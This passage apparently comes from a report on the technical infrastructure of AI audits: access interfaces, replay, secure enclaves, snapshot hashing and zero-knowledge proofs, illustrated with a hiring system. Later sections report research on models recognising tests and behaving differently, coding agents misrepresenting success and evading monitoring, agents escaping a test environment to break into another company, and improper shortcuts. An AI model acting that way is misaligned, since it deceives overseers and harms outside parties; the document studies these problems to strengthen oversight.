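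Few interfaces exist that give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for AI audits and draws on interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. The catalogue includes 184 tools for setting standards, such as checklists and statements of principle, and 116 for measuring performance. Only about a dozen provided controlled access, and for-profit companies had built three quarters of those. The search ended in September 2023 and covered mainly English-language tools, so more may exist now.

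### What the interface should do

Eight operations would cover most of the tests an auditor of the hiring system needs. Most of these operations refer to a snapshot, a frozen, identified version of the whole system, including its model, rules, prompts and filters.

| Operation | Question | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List snapshots | Which versions ran, and when? | A period | An identifier, dates and hashes for each version | The list covers the model but leaves out rules and prompts |
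| Read settings | What were the system's instructions? | A snapshot and a component | The exact rule, threshold or prompt | The output is the written policy, which differs from the software |
| Submit queries, singly or in batches | How does the system treat these cases? | A snapshot and test applications | The result of every step for each application | A rate limit cuts the batch short |
| Replay a past case | Does the same version reach the same result again? | An application number and a snapshot | The old and new results side by side | The replay uses today's date |
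| Change one input | Does this detail affect the result? | A case, a field and a new value | Both results, and the step at which they diverge | The old value remains elsewhere, such as a name in a cover letter |
| Switch off a component | How much does this part contribute? | A snapshot, a component and a batch | Results with and without the component | Later steps crash because they need its output |
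| Export a log extract | What happened to these applicants? | A period and a list of fields | Log entries with their hashes | Anonymisation has removed a field the auditor needs |
| Draw a random sample | What do typical cases look like? | A sample size and a random seed | The selected cases | The list of cases is incomplete |

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists more than 30 kinds of access that a company can give an auditor. Several correspond to operations in the table. "Sampling interfaces" let the auditor submit queries, "model specifications" include system prompts and other settings, and "low-mitigation model variants" are versions with most of their safeguards switched off. The list also includes board minutes, interviews and informal conversations with staff, which no software interface can replace. It doesn't mention replaying past cases, perhaps because it is mainly concerned with what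 a model could do in future. An auditor of a hiring system also has to explain what happened to people who have already applied.

To replay a past decision, the interface has to set the software's clock back to the original date and restore anything else the system looked up at the time, such as the list of open jobs. The date matters because the eligibility rule counts its two years of unbroken work back from the day the software runs. If an auditor replays March applications in October without resetting the clock, the software will find no job after March and reject almost all of them. If a replay under the original conditions still gives a different result from the log, the log may be wrong, the snapshot may be the wrong one, or the system may behave partly at random. Running the replay several times helps the auditor tell randomness from the other two causes.

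A random sample needs to be protected from manipulation by both the employer and the auditor. The employer first sends the auditor the number of applications in the period, say 12,000, and a hash of the numbered list. The auditor then chooses a random seed, and a program that both sides can inspect turns the seed into 100 numbers between 1 and 12,000. The employer can't rearrange the list to hide bad cases because it fixed the list before it knew the seed. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions random sampling of logs among the safeguards for its highest levels of assurance, but it takes so little work that even a modest audit should include it.

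### How much detail to export

Employers have good reasons to remove personal details from log extracts, but doing so can make the evidence less reliable. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to compare results between groups, one of the simplest tasks in auditing, yet common ways of minimising and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the error. The paper also warns that an organisation could take credit for cooperating while releasing poor data that hides differences between groups.

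The employer could instead export totals and add a small random number to each, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is among them. Differential privacy is a formal version of this method. It works well for large groups. If the random number is 10, a count of 350 successful applicants out of 1,000 becomes 360, and the selection rate rises from 35% to 36%. But if 8 of 20 women over 50 were successful, the same random number would raise their selection rate from 40% to 90%. For small groups, the auditor needs to calculate from the exact records, if necessary inside the employer's system.

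### A session with matched applications

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's name affects whether their application reaches a recruiter. The auditor freezes the current snapshot so that an update during the session can't cause a difference, then makes two versions of each of 400 applications, one with a name common in group A and the other with a name common in group B. The name also has to change in the cover letter and email address, but everything else stays the same.

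| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions reach a recruiter | 170 |
| Neither version reaches a recruiter | 182 |
| Only the version with the group A name does | 36 |
| Only the version with the group B name does | 12 |

A name from group B lowers the chance of reaching a recruiter by 6 percentage points (24 of 400), plus or minus about 3 points. An auditor who could only submit applications could learn no more than this, and would probably attribute the drop to the scoring model.

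With the full interface, the auditor can replay the 48 pairs that diverged and compare the two versions step by step.

| Step at which the versions diverge | Only A passes | Only B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | 26 | 0 |
| Scoring model | 10 | 12 |

This is odd because the eligibility rule doesn't use names. The auditor looks at what the rule received. In all 26 pairs, the version with the group B name has one job fewer. The program that converts application forms into separate fields had read the second half of a two-part surname as part of the work history and dropped a job. The rule then detected a career break that never happened. Two-part surnames are more common in group B, and the employer had not considered the conversion program a component.

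To confirm the cause, the auditor switches off the conversion program and enters the fields for these 26 pairs by hand. Both versions now get the same result in every pair. The other 22 differences come from the scoring model, which reads the name along with the rest of the application. They favour group A in 10 cases and group B in 12, so there is no sign that the model favours either group's names, although 400 pairs are too few to rule out an advantage of almost 2 points for group A. The auditor should still report these cases, because the name alone decides whether a recruiter sees about one application in 18. The employer could prevent this by hiding names from the model.

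The result depends on which names the auditor chooses. If all the names from group B had been short, the auditor would not have found the fault. Names can also suggest an applicant's age or social class, so the auditor should use many names from each group, preferably ones that real applicants have.

### Six ways to deliver access

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. Many AI companies sell access to their models through a public API. The hiring system has no public API, but anyone can use the application website in much the same way.

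| Form | What the auditor works with | What it protects | What it prevents or makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The access any customer has | The auditor's independence, since nobody has to approve the tests | Reading settings and logs, replaying cases, switching off parts |
| Research API | Wider access for approved outsiders | Personal data, and the service from overload | Keeping the purpose of a test secret |
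| Test copy | A separate copy of the system | Real applicants and the live service | Observing real recruiters; the copy may also differ from the live system |
| Secure room | An isolated room or digital workspace with the records inside | Personal data and confidential documents | Using the auditor's own tools, or rechecking the records later |
| Secure enclave | A protected computing environment that hides each side's material from the other | The model from the auditor, and the tests from the auditee | Improvising, because both sides approve the code in advance |
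| On-site work | Staff, documents and internal tools | Company secrets, through supervision | Working unobserved |

A test copy of the hiring system with the eight operations would be the best basis for an audit. The auditor could run the matched applications there without showing recruiters invented applicants, and could examine sensitive log entries in a secure room. The auditor could also submit a few applications through the public website as an independent check.

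Some auditors prefer to work entirely from outside the system. A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed called inside access a potential trap because it gives such a limited view, and argued that the outputs are what affect people. That is a good argument for a journalist who wants to show that a system does harm, but it is less convincing for an auditor who also has to say which part caused it. In the example above, an outsider would have found the 6-point gap but not the conversion program.

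Outside access can also disappear. Some interviewees complained that platforms had made their APIs expensive or unreliable. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

Research APIs are meant to give outsiders better access, but applicants often have to explain in advance what they intend to test. One interviewee feared that this would help platforms cover up problems, and wanted companies to be required to offer an "inspectability API" instead, a standard interface that researchers could use to test different user profiles and locations. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes an earlier idea by the researcher Deborah Raji, in which a regulator would arrange data access for certified auditors. Auditors might then be able to explain their plans to the regulator without alerting the company.

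### Rate limits and sample size

A rate limit caps how many queries a user may send in a given time. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites as well as their APIs. On the websites, they kept to 150 queries every three hours to respect the companies' rate limits and reduce the risk of being treated as bots. At that rate, asking all 28,659 questions in six standard tests once would have taken almost 24 days. They used 858 of the questions, which takes about 17 hours.

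This worked because other researchers had already identified the most informative questions. An auditor with a new fairness test has no such selection and needs the full sample. Measuring the gap between groups A and B to within 4 percentage points takes about 2,350 applications, or 47 hours at the same rate. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 9,400, or almost eight days.

The system may also change during a slow test. If the auditor submits all of group A's applications in the first week and all of group B's in the second, an update in between could look like discrimination. Wang and colleagues sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other. They also opened a new browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. An auditor without a frozen snapshot should submit matched applications in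 the same way.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "permissive rate limits" for auditors. Companies need some limit, since large numbers of queries can overload a service or help someone copy a model. But an hourly limit has little to do with how many queries an audit requires. It would be better for the auditor to calculate the necessary sample size first, then agree with the company on a total for the whole audit, including some queries reserved for following up unexpected results.

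### A double-blind pilot

An auditor who sends test questions to a company's API also gives the company a copy of them. The company might train its next model on them, even by accident, and the test would lose its value. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but companies seldom hand over a valuable model. A secure enclave is meant to keep the company from seeing the questions and the auditor from copying the model.

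An enclave is a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check that the enclave is running the program they expect before they send it anything.

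Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a model's owner and an outside evaluator can share an enclave with the help of PySyft, an open-source program from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The two sides agree to work together and prepare the model, the test questions and the code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
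3. Each side requests the signed hash of the enclave's software.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its material, so that the other can write code that fits.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code, and may black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews and approves the code.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

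The blacked-out code is the difficult part because it could contain an instruction to copy the test questions and send them out. PySyft addresses this with a list of permitted operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data. The enclave confirms that the blacked-out code uses only operations on the list.

In the main pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. The enclave ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts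 about content that is harmful in Singapore.

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. According to the technical report, however, nobody could check all of the code against the list of permitted operations, because some of Google's code used proprietary methods and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the unchecked code, and the pilot also relied on its services to sign and verify the enclave's attestation.

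This arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, which are probably the more common problem. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have less reason to rely on it. Running the enclave in another company's cloud and having someone else verify the attestation would help, but the unchecked code would remain.

The pilot is still an advance on a 2024 trial with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial used only public material, so neither side risked exposing secrets. The new pilot is evidence that two organisations would trust an enclave with real secrets, but its report gives no scores, so readers can't use it to judge how safe the model is. Trask and colleagues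 found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck, rather than computing power, and put the enclave's overhead at under 5%. The team has yet to try using many connected processors, which the largest models would need.

The employer's scoring model is hardly valuable enough to justify this effort. An enclave would make more sense for the bought-in agent, whose supplier has a model to protect. Similar software could protect the applicants' records. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to study a language model's non-public training data using PySyft, without revealing the data. An auditor could examine the hiring system's training data in the same way, by running queries on the records and receiving only the answers.

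### Who gets to choose the tests

Secure forms of access tend to give the auditee more control over the audit. In an enclave, the auditor can keep the test questions secret, but each new program needs the auditee's approval. If the first results suggest an unexpected problem, the auditor may have to wait for another code review before investigating it. The session with the matched applications would have gone badly under this rule because the auditor did not know about the conversion program until the replays pointed to it.

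On-site work can be even more restrictive. OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers may have seen documents unavailable to other outsiders, but an ordinary customer of a public API can ask a question without agreeing on it beforehand.

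*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the tests, but it also suggests that companies could give auditors monitored devices. These recommendations can conflict, because a company that sees which files an auditor opens can guess what the auditor suspects. To avoid this, someone else could keep the monitoring records and open them only after a suspected leak. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, suggests a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side what it needs to know. It warns that companies might resist giving up control, and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased.

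A simpler protection is for the employer and the auditor to agree on limits instead of individual tests. They could set how many queries the auditor may send, which data may leave the employer's premises and which actions the test copy must block. The auditor would need no further permission for tests within those limits.

### One format for different systems

Auditors would save a lot of time if every system offered the same operations and returned results in the same format. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", along with their columns and how to join them. The researchers found no tools designed to help with this task in AI audits.

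In the two industrial projects behind AuditMAI, Waltersdorfer and colleagues found that components written in different programming languages produced records in several formats, and the team could change the structure of only some of the logs. One project concerned a federal agency's system for extracting information from environmental permits. Its auditors included staff with no background in machine learning, who wanted to know, for example, the system's average confidence for each type of information over time.

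AuditMAI's design has four services. The first suggests audit questions based on a description of the system, and the second works out which records could answer them and where to collect those records. The third stores the records and combines them into a common structure. The fourth lets auditors analyse them through a dashboard, ready-made queries or their own queries. Offering both kinds of query seems right for the hiring system too. A regulator could use a ready-made query to get selection rates by group, while a specialist looking for the cause of a gap would need to write new ones. But the team has built only part of the design in its prototype, AuditBox, and has not yet evaluated it thoroughly. Two projects are also a small basis for a general standard.

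Standard tools can bring in assumptions that don't fit the system being audited. Waltersdorfer and colleagues cite the World Privacy Forum's finding that many popular fairness tools use the US four-fifths rule. An auditor in Europe could easily report a "pass" that has no legal meaning there. Systems also differ in what counts as a case. It might be a job application in a hiring system, a conversation in a chatbot or a study in a health data platform.

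A standard could therefore specify the eight operations and a few basic fields, such as the case number, snapshot, step, time, input and output. The rest could be left to each system's own description. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, though those standards may not cover anything as specific as replay.

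Until a standard exists, someone has to translate each system's records into a form the auditor can use, and that can introduce errors. The auditor can check the translation by submitting a test application with a distinctive value in every field, then exporting the log entry and looking for each value.

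## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An auditor can run every test correctly and still be wrong about the system that applicants face. The employer might change the hiring system a week after the audit. The employer might also have given the auditor a different version from the one it uses, or only the favorable records. Or the bought-in agent might write to test candidates differently from real ones because something in the test cases shows that they are tests.

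None of this requires bad faith. Engineers usually update a system to improve it, and someone could export the wrong version by mistake.

### Changes after the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and software, and people change how they use them. It recommends that auditors attach validity conditions (the assumptions a finding depends on) to each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

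The main condition for the hiring system is that the employer still uses the audited snapshot. To make this easy to check, the auditor can hash each component separately and then hash the list of hashes. If anyone changes the threshold from 0.6 to 0.65, the final hash changes, and the list shows which component changed.

An identifier for the model alone is not enough to confirm that the audited system is the one in use. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of two Anthropic products, both use the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers. A hash of the model's weights would be identical for both, although they may respond differently to the same request.

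Some changes don't alter any of the hashes. If the employer starts advertising in different places, different people will apply, and the impact ratio may fall without any change to the software. The supplier may also update the agent's language model on its own servers, where the employer can't hash it. The auditor should agree with the employer in advance on which events require new tests.

| Change | What the auditor does |
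|---|---|
| The employer changes the rule, threshold, model, filter or prompt | Reruns the standard tests on the new snapshot, from end to end |
| The supplier updates the agent's language model or connects it to a new tool | Repeats the tests of the agent before the employer switches over |
| The employer uses the system for a new kind of job or in a new country | Checks training data, languages and selection rates for the new applicants |
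| The impact ratio for the past 12 months falls below 0.8 | Looks for the cause and repeats the affected tests |
| Complaints point to a serious fault | Investigates, and suspends the affected finding in the meantime |

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar list for general AI models. It suggests retesting after significant model updates, fine-tuning for a specific field, new tools such as web search, or longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. It also suggests retesting when outside research lets users get new abilities out of an old model.

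A trigger based on results has to allow for chance. Suppose 500 people from each group apply every month, and in the long run the system passes 40% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.875. The ratio for a single month would fall below 0.8 about one time in seven. The ratio for a full year would almost never fall that low, which is why the table uses 12 months. But a yearly figure responds slowly to a real problem, so the auditor should also look at the monthly figures and investigate a sharp drop.

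### A different system or selected evidence

Selected evidence is hard to spot because every record in it can be genuine. Suppose the system really passes 40% of group A and 30% of group B. The ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. With 500 applicants per group each month, any one month has a 23% chance of reaching 0.8 by luck. An employer that may choose which of 12 months to submit has a 96% chance of having at least one that meets the rule, while the figures for the whole year would meet it less than 1% of the time.

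The auditor should therefore choose the period or examine all of it. The same applies to tests the employer ran itself. If the employer ran a fairness test ten times and submits one result, the auditor needs the other nine.

To detect a substituted system, the auditor needs cases that the employer had no chance to prepare. Goyal and colleagues' probes looked for false answers in the responses themselves, but an auditor with the snapshot and the log can compare the two. Without notice, the auditor draws random applications from the previous week, replays them on the audited snapshot and checks whether the results match the log. If the auditor announced the date in advance, the employer could use the audited version for only the week being checked.

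Comparing scores is better than comparing decisions because the auditor can detect a different version with fewer applications. Suppose the employer handles 1% of applications with another version, which reaches a different decision from the audited version in a fifth of those cases. Only 0.2% of all decisions would differ, so the auditor would need to check about 1,500 applications for a 95% chance of finding a difference. If the other version nearly always gives a slightly different score, comparing scores gives the same chance with about 300 applications.

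An employer could also falsify the log, so the auditor should get some cases from elsewhere, for instance by asking applicants for their decision letters.

Auditors of AI companies have a harder time getting live records. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations because they are private, so often only the companies can examine the most informative evidence. Some outsiders use public data instead. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and Transluce's own use. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. An employer can give auditors live records more easily, by agreeing to sampling in the audit contract.

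### Models that respond to signs of a test

The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 revealed that software in the company's diesel cars reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Measuring emissions on the road exposed the deception, but comparing software versions would not have, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a company could build the same kind of deception into a machine-learning system, where it would be harder to find.

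Language models can also respond differently to tests without anyone planning it. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that need not imply consciousness. This matters to auditors because a model's output may depend on signs that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The dataset had 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use 89% of the time. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic,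 OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, and all three companies have since released newer models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research found the same ability in several Chinese models.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly. The real conversations they used came from public sources and may differ from what a company's own users write.

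Models often don't mention that they may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. A simple classifier could distinguish test questions from real conversations using only the models' activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites a similar gap in Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with 6.5% unspoken awareness and 0.8% spoken. An auditor who searches the agent's messages for remarks about tests would therefore miss most cases.

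### Whether test recognition changes the results

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, tested this with OpenAI by editing the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. When the researchers removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence of an effect because the researchers changed the reasoning directly instead of looking for a correlation.

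The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a single sentence, in a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. When told that its task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without that sentence. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed (53% with the sentence and 57% without it).

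However, models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test, or a wrong one, shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This might also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed what the test was about.

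An auditor can't correct for a model's recognition of a test by subtracting a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. Companies could help by publishing estimates of the effect. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since a reader can't tell from the 43% figure alone whether the model is safer or less safe than the audit suggests.

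### Comparing live and test outputs

In the hiring system, the agent is the main concern because it reads whole messages, which can contain many signs of a test. Suppose the auditor invents 500 candidates who are returning from parental leave, and the agent offers 96% of them the full choice of interview times. In the live log, it offered the full choice to only 88% of 500 real candidates returning from leave. The difference is 8 percentage points, plus or minus about 3, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

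The auditor then replays the 500 real cases on the audited snapshot, with the original calendar restored. If the agent offers the full choice to 96% of the real candidates, the employer was probably using a different version. If the figure is 88%, the version is probably the right one, and the invented cases were unlike the real ones. They might have differed in content or looked like tests. To find out which, the auditor can add an obvious sign of a test, such as a made-up email address, to copies of the real cases and see whether the results change.

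Real conversations also help before a new version goes live. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model rewrite the last reply without seeing the original. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts chosen for their difficulty predicted the direction in 7. The new models identified these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real traffic.

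The method's predictions can still be far off. It predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools a model could use. Predictions based on public conversations were weaker but still useful, so outside auditors could use the method without a company's private data.

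The ordinary remedies answer different problems, so an audit needs several of them.

| Remedy | Later changes | Substituted system or selected evidence | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | Detects changes to the software and settings | Detects a substitute if the auditor can check the live system | No help |
| Unannounced sampling of live cases | Detects changes in results | The main remedy, if the auditor draws the sample | Avoids it, because the cases are real |
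| Comparing live and test outputs | Shows that something differs | Shows that something differs | The main remedy |
| Validity conditions and re-audit triggers | The main remedy | Little help, since the employer may not report a change | No help |

A determined employer could still prepare false versions of both the system and the log. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes its two highest levels of assurance as not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out significant deception. Cryptography can prevent some kinds of deception.

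### Commitments and hardware attestation

A commitment ties the employer to one model without revealing it. The employer combines the model file with a secret random number, hashes the result and gives only the hash to the auditor. The employer can't later pass off another model as the committed one, because the hash would not match, and the auditor can't work out the model from the hash. The auditor should receive the commitment before disclosing any test cases, so that the employer can't adjust the model to them.

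A commitment alone doesn't show which model the employer runs. Hardware attestation can help. In Google's pilot, a chip signed a hash of the software it was running. The employer could run its live scoring model on such hardware, and the auditor could check that the attested software includes the committed model.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier systems in which protected hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary processing, a modest slowdown. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model or make the attestation unreliable. An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. If the employer has ten servers, the auditor needs attestations from all ten and some evidence that there are no others.

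### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the employer can prove that a committed model produced a certain result without revealing the model or asking the auditor to trust any hardware. Suppose a simple scoring model adds 500 times an applicant's years of experience to 40 times their test result, and the employer keeps the numbers 500 and 40 secret. An applicant with 4 years of experience and a test result of 95 gets 500 × 4 + 40 × 95 = 5,800, which stands for a score of 0.58.

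1. The employer converts the model into an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. For other operations, such as turning negative numbers into zero, the circuit uses a table of allowed inputs and outputs.
2. The employer commits to the circuit, the secret numbers and the tables.
3. The two sides fix the list of approved applications with a single hash, called a Merkle root. The employer can later prove that an application is on the list without showing the others.
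4. The employer runs the model and records every intermediate result, here 2,000 and 3,800. Its software encodes these results in a polynomial and commits to it.
5. The software calculates the polynomial's value at a few points. It derives the points from a hash of the earlier steps, so the employer can't choose convenient ones.
6. The auditor's program checks these values against the commitment, the application and the claimed score, then accepts or rejects the proof.

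In the notation of Scaramuzza and colleagues, the employer proves that it knows a secret *w* for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x is the public input and y is the public output. A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than one million points. The software picks from more than 10⁷⁰ points, so a false calculation has practically no chance of passing.

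Although the proof itself reveals nothing about the secret numbers, the auditor could work out both 500 and 40 from two suitable applications and their scores. Real models have far more numbers, but the employer should not assume that the proof fully protects a simple model.

Converting a model to whole numbers also changes its scores by up to 0.1% with current tools. At a threshold of 0.6, applicants who score between 0.5994 and 0.6006 could get a different decision from the converted model. The employer could avoid this discrepancy by using the converted model for real decisions too.

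### Proving a property, and what it costs

The same technique can prove a property of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves claims about the training of language models. The auditor sees the model's architecture, the texts used to evaluate it, a commitment to its weights and one claimed number, such as a score, but not the weights themselves. The employer could similarly prove that its committed model passes 60% of group A and 50% of group B on an agreed list of applications.

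Scaramuzza and colleagues built software that manages such audits and measured it on an Apple M4 Pro workstation. They proved individual results but did not prove fairness, and they use a bank's credit model only as an illustration. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a figure for a tool called zkLLM on a much larger language model.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one result |
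|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the tool |
| Small neural network on credit data | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds |
| MobileNet-v2, an image classifier, in five sizes | 0.4 to 3.5 million | About 7.8 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023 | 7 billion | 388 seconds |

The auditor can check these proofs quickly, in a fraction of a second for the two smallest models and 2.4 seconds for Llama.

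The MobileNet figures need some caution. The largest version does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest but took no longer to prove. Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute this to their tool, which padded all five circuits to the same length. They ran each version only once, so it would be good to see the result repeated.

These times are practical for the employer's scoring model. If the model has about 7,800 parameters, proving the scores of all 12,000 applications in a year would take two and a half hours. That is over 100,000 times as long as calculating the scores, which takes less than a second.

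Proofs are harder to produce for the agent's language model. At 388 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 messages would take four and a half days, and commercial models may be far larger than Llama-2-7B. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by proving a language model one layer at a time. One part of a layer took 6 seconds to prove at a width of 512, which is a small fraction of a large model's width. But the attention part, which relates the words in a text to each other, needed over 128 gigabytes of memory at that width.

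One solution is to prove only a random sample of the messages. The supplier first commits to all 1,000 messages, and the auditor then picks the ones that need proofs. If another model wrote 2% of the messages, about 150 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Those proofs would take about 16 hours. The supplier must not know in advance which messages the auditor will pick.

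Another solution is to accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method that commits to a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and lets the auditor check a small selection of them. This method assumes that different computations leave distinguishable values, while a full proof relies on established cryptography. The faster method seems reasonable for routine monitoring, but a full proof would be better evidence in a dispute.

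A powerful enough quantum computer could forge even full proofs made with the two tools Scaramuzza and colleagues tested. They accept this risk for audits that matter for five to ten years and recommend other methods for archives that must last longer.

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. With the relaxed eligibility rule, for example, the employer could prove that its scoring model meets the four-fifths rule even though the hiring system as a whole fails it. The auditor should therefore write the criterion first and then check that the proof covers every component the criterion depends on.

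The data can be unsuitable too. The Merkle root proves that the employer used the approved applications, but someone still has to check that those applications are representative of real applicants. If the employer compiled the list and left out people with career breaks, the proof would still be valid, but the result would be misleading. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the list at random from all applications.

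Hiding the tests from the employer is harder, because the employer has to run the model on them to produce a zero-knowledge proof. If the auditor wants to reuse the tests next year, a secure enclave would be more suitable.

Proofs don't help with test recognition either. If a committed model answers differently when it detects signs of a test, the employer can prove that the test answers came from that model, but they will still be a poor guide to how it treats real candidates.

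A proof about a committed model doesn't show that the model is used for every applicant. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". An employer could keep producing proofs with the audited model while using another for warehouse jobs. They suggest hardware attestation, signed records of which model the servers load, or a hash chain that links every application and result to the commitment.

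The employer could also give each applicant a receipt with a hash of their application, their result and the model's commitment. The auditor could then ask a random sample of applicants for their receipts and look for them in the chain. A receipt missing from the chain would suggest that the employer handled the application outside the audited system. If the receipt is there, the auditor can ask for a proof that the committed model produced that applicant's result.

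## Independence and the terms of access

An auditor can use random samples, replays and seeded errors only if the employer agrees to them, and can tell applicants about a fault only if the contract allows publication. Suppose the employer hires an auditor to examine only the scoring model, which meets the four-fifths rule although the hiring system as a whole fails it. The auditor would correctly report that the model meets the rule, and the employer could then announce that its system had passed an independent audit.

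### When a third-party audit amounts to self-assessment

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare AI audits with audits in fields such as finance, pollution control and nursing homes. They conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee selects and pays the auditor, the auditee decides the scope and the access, and little action is required after the audit.

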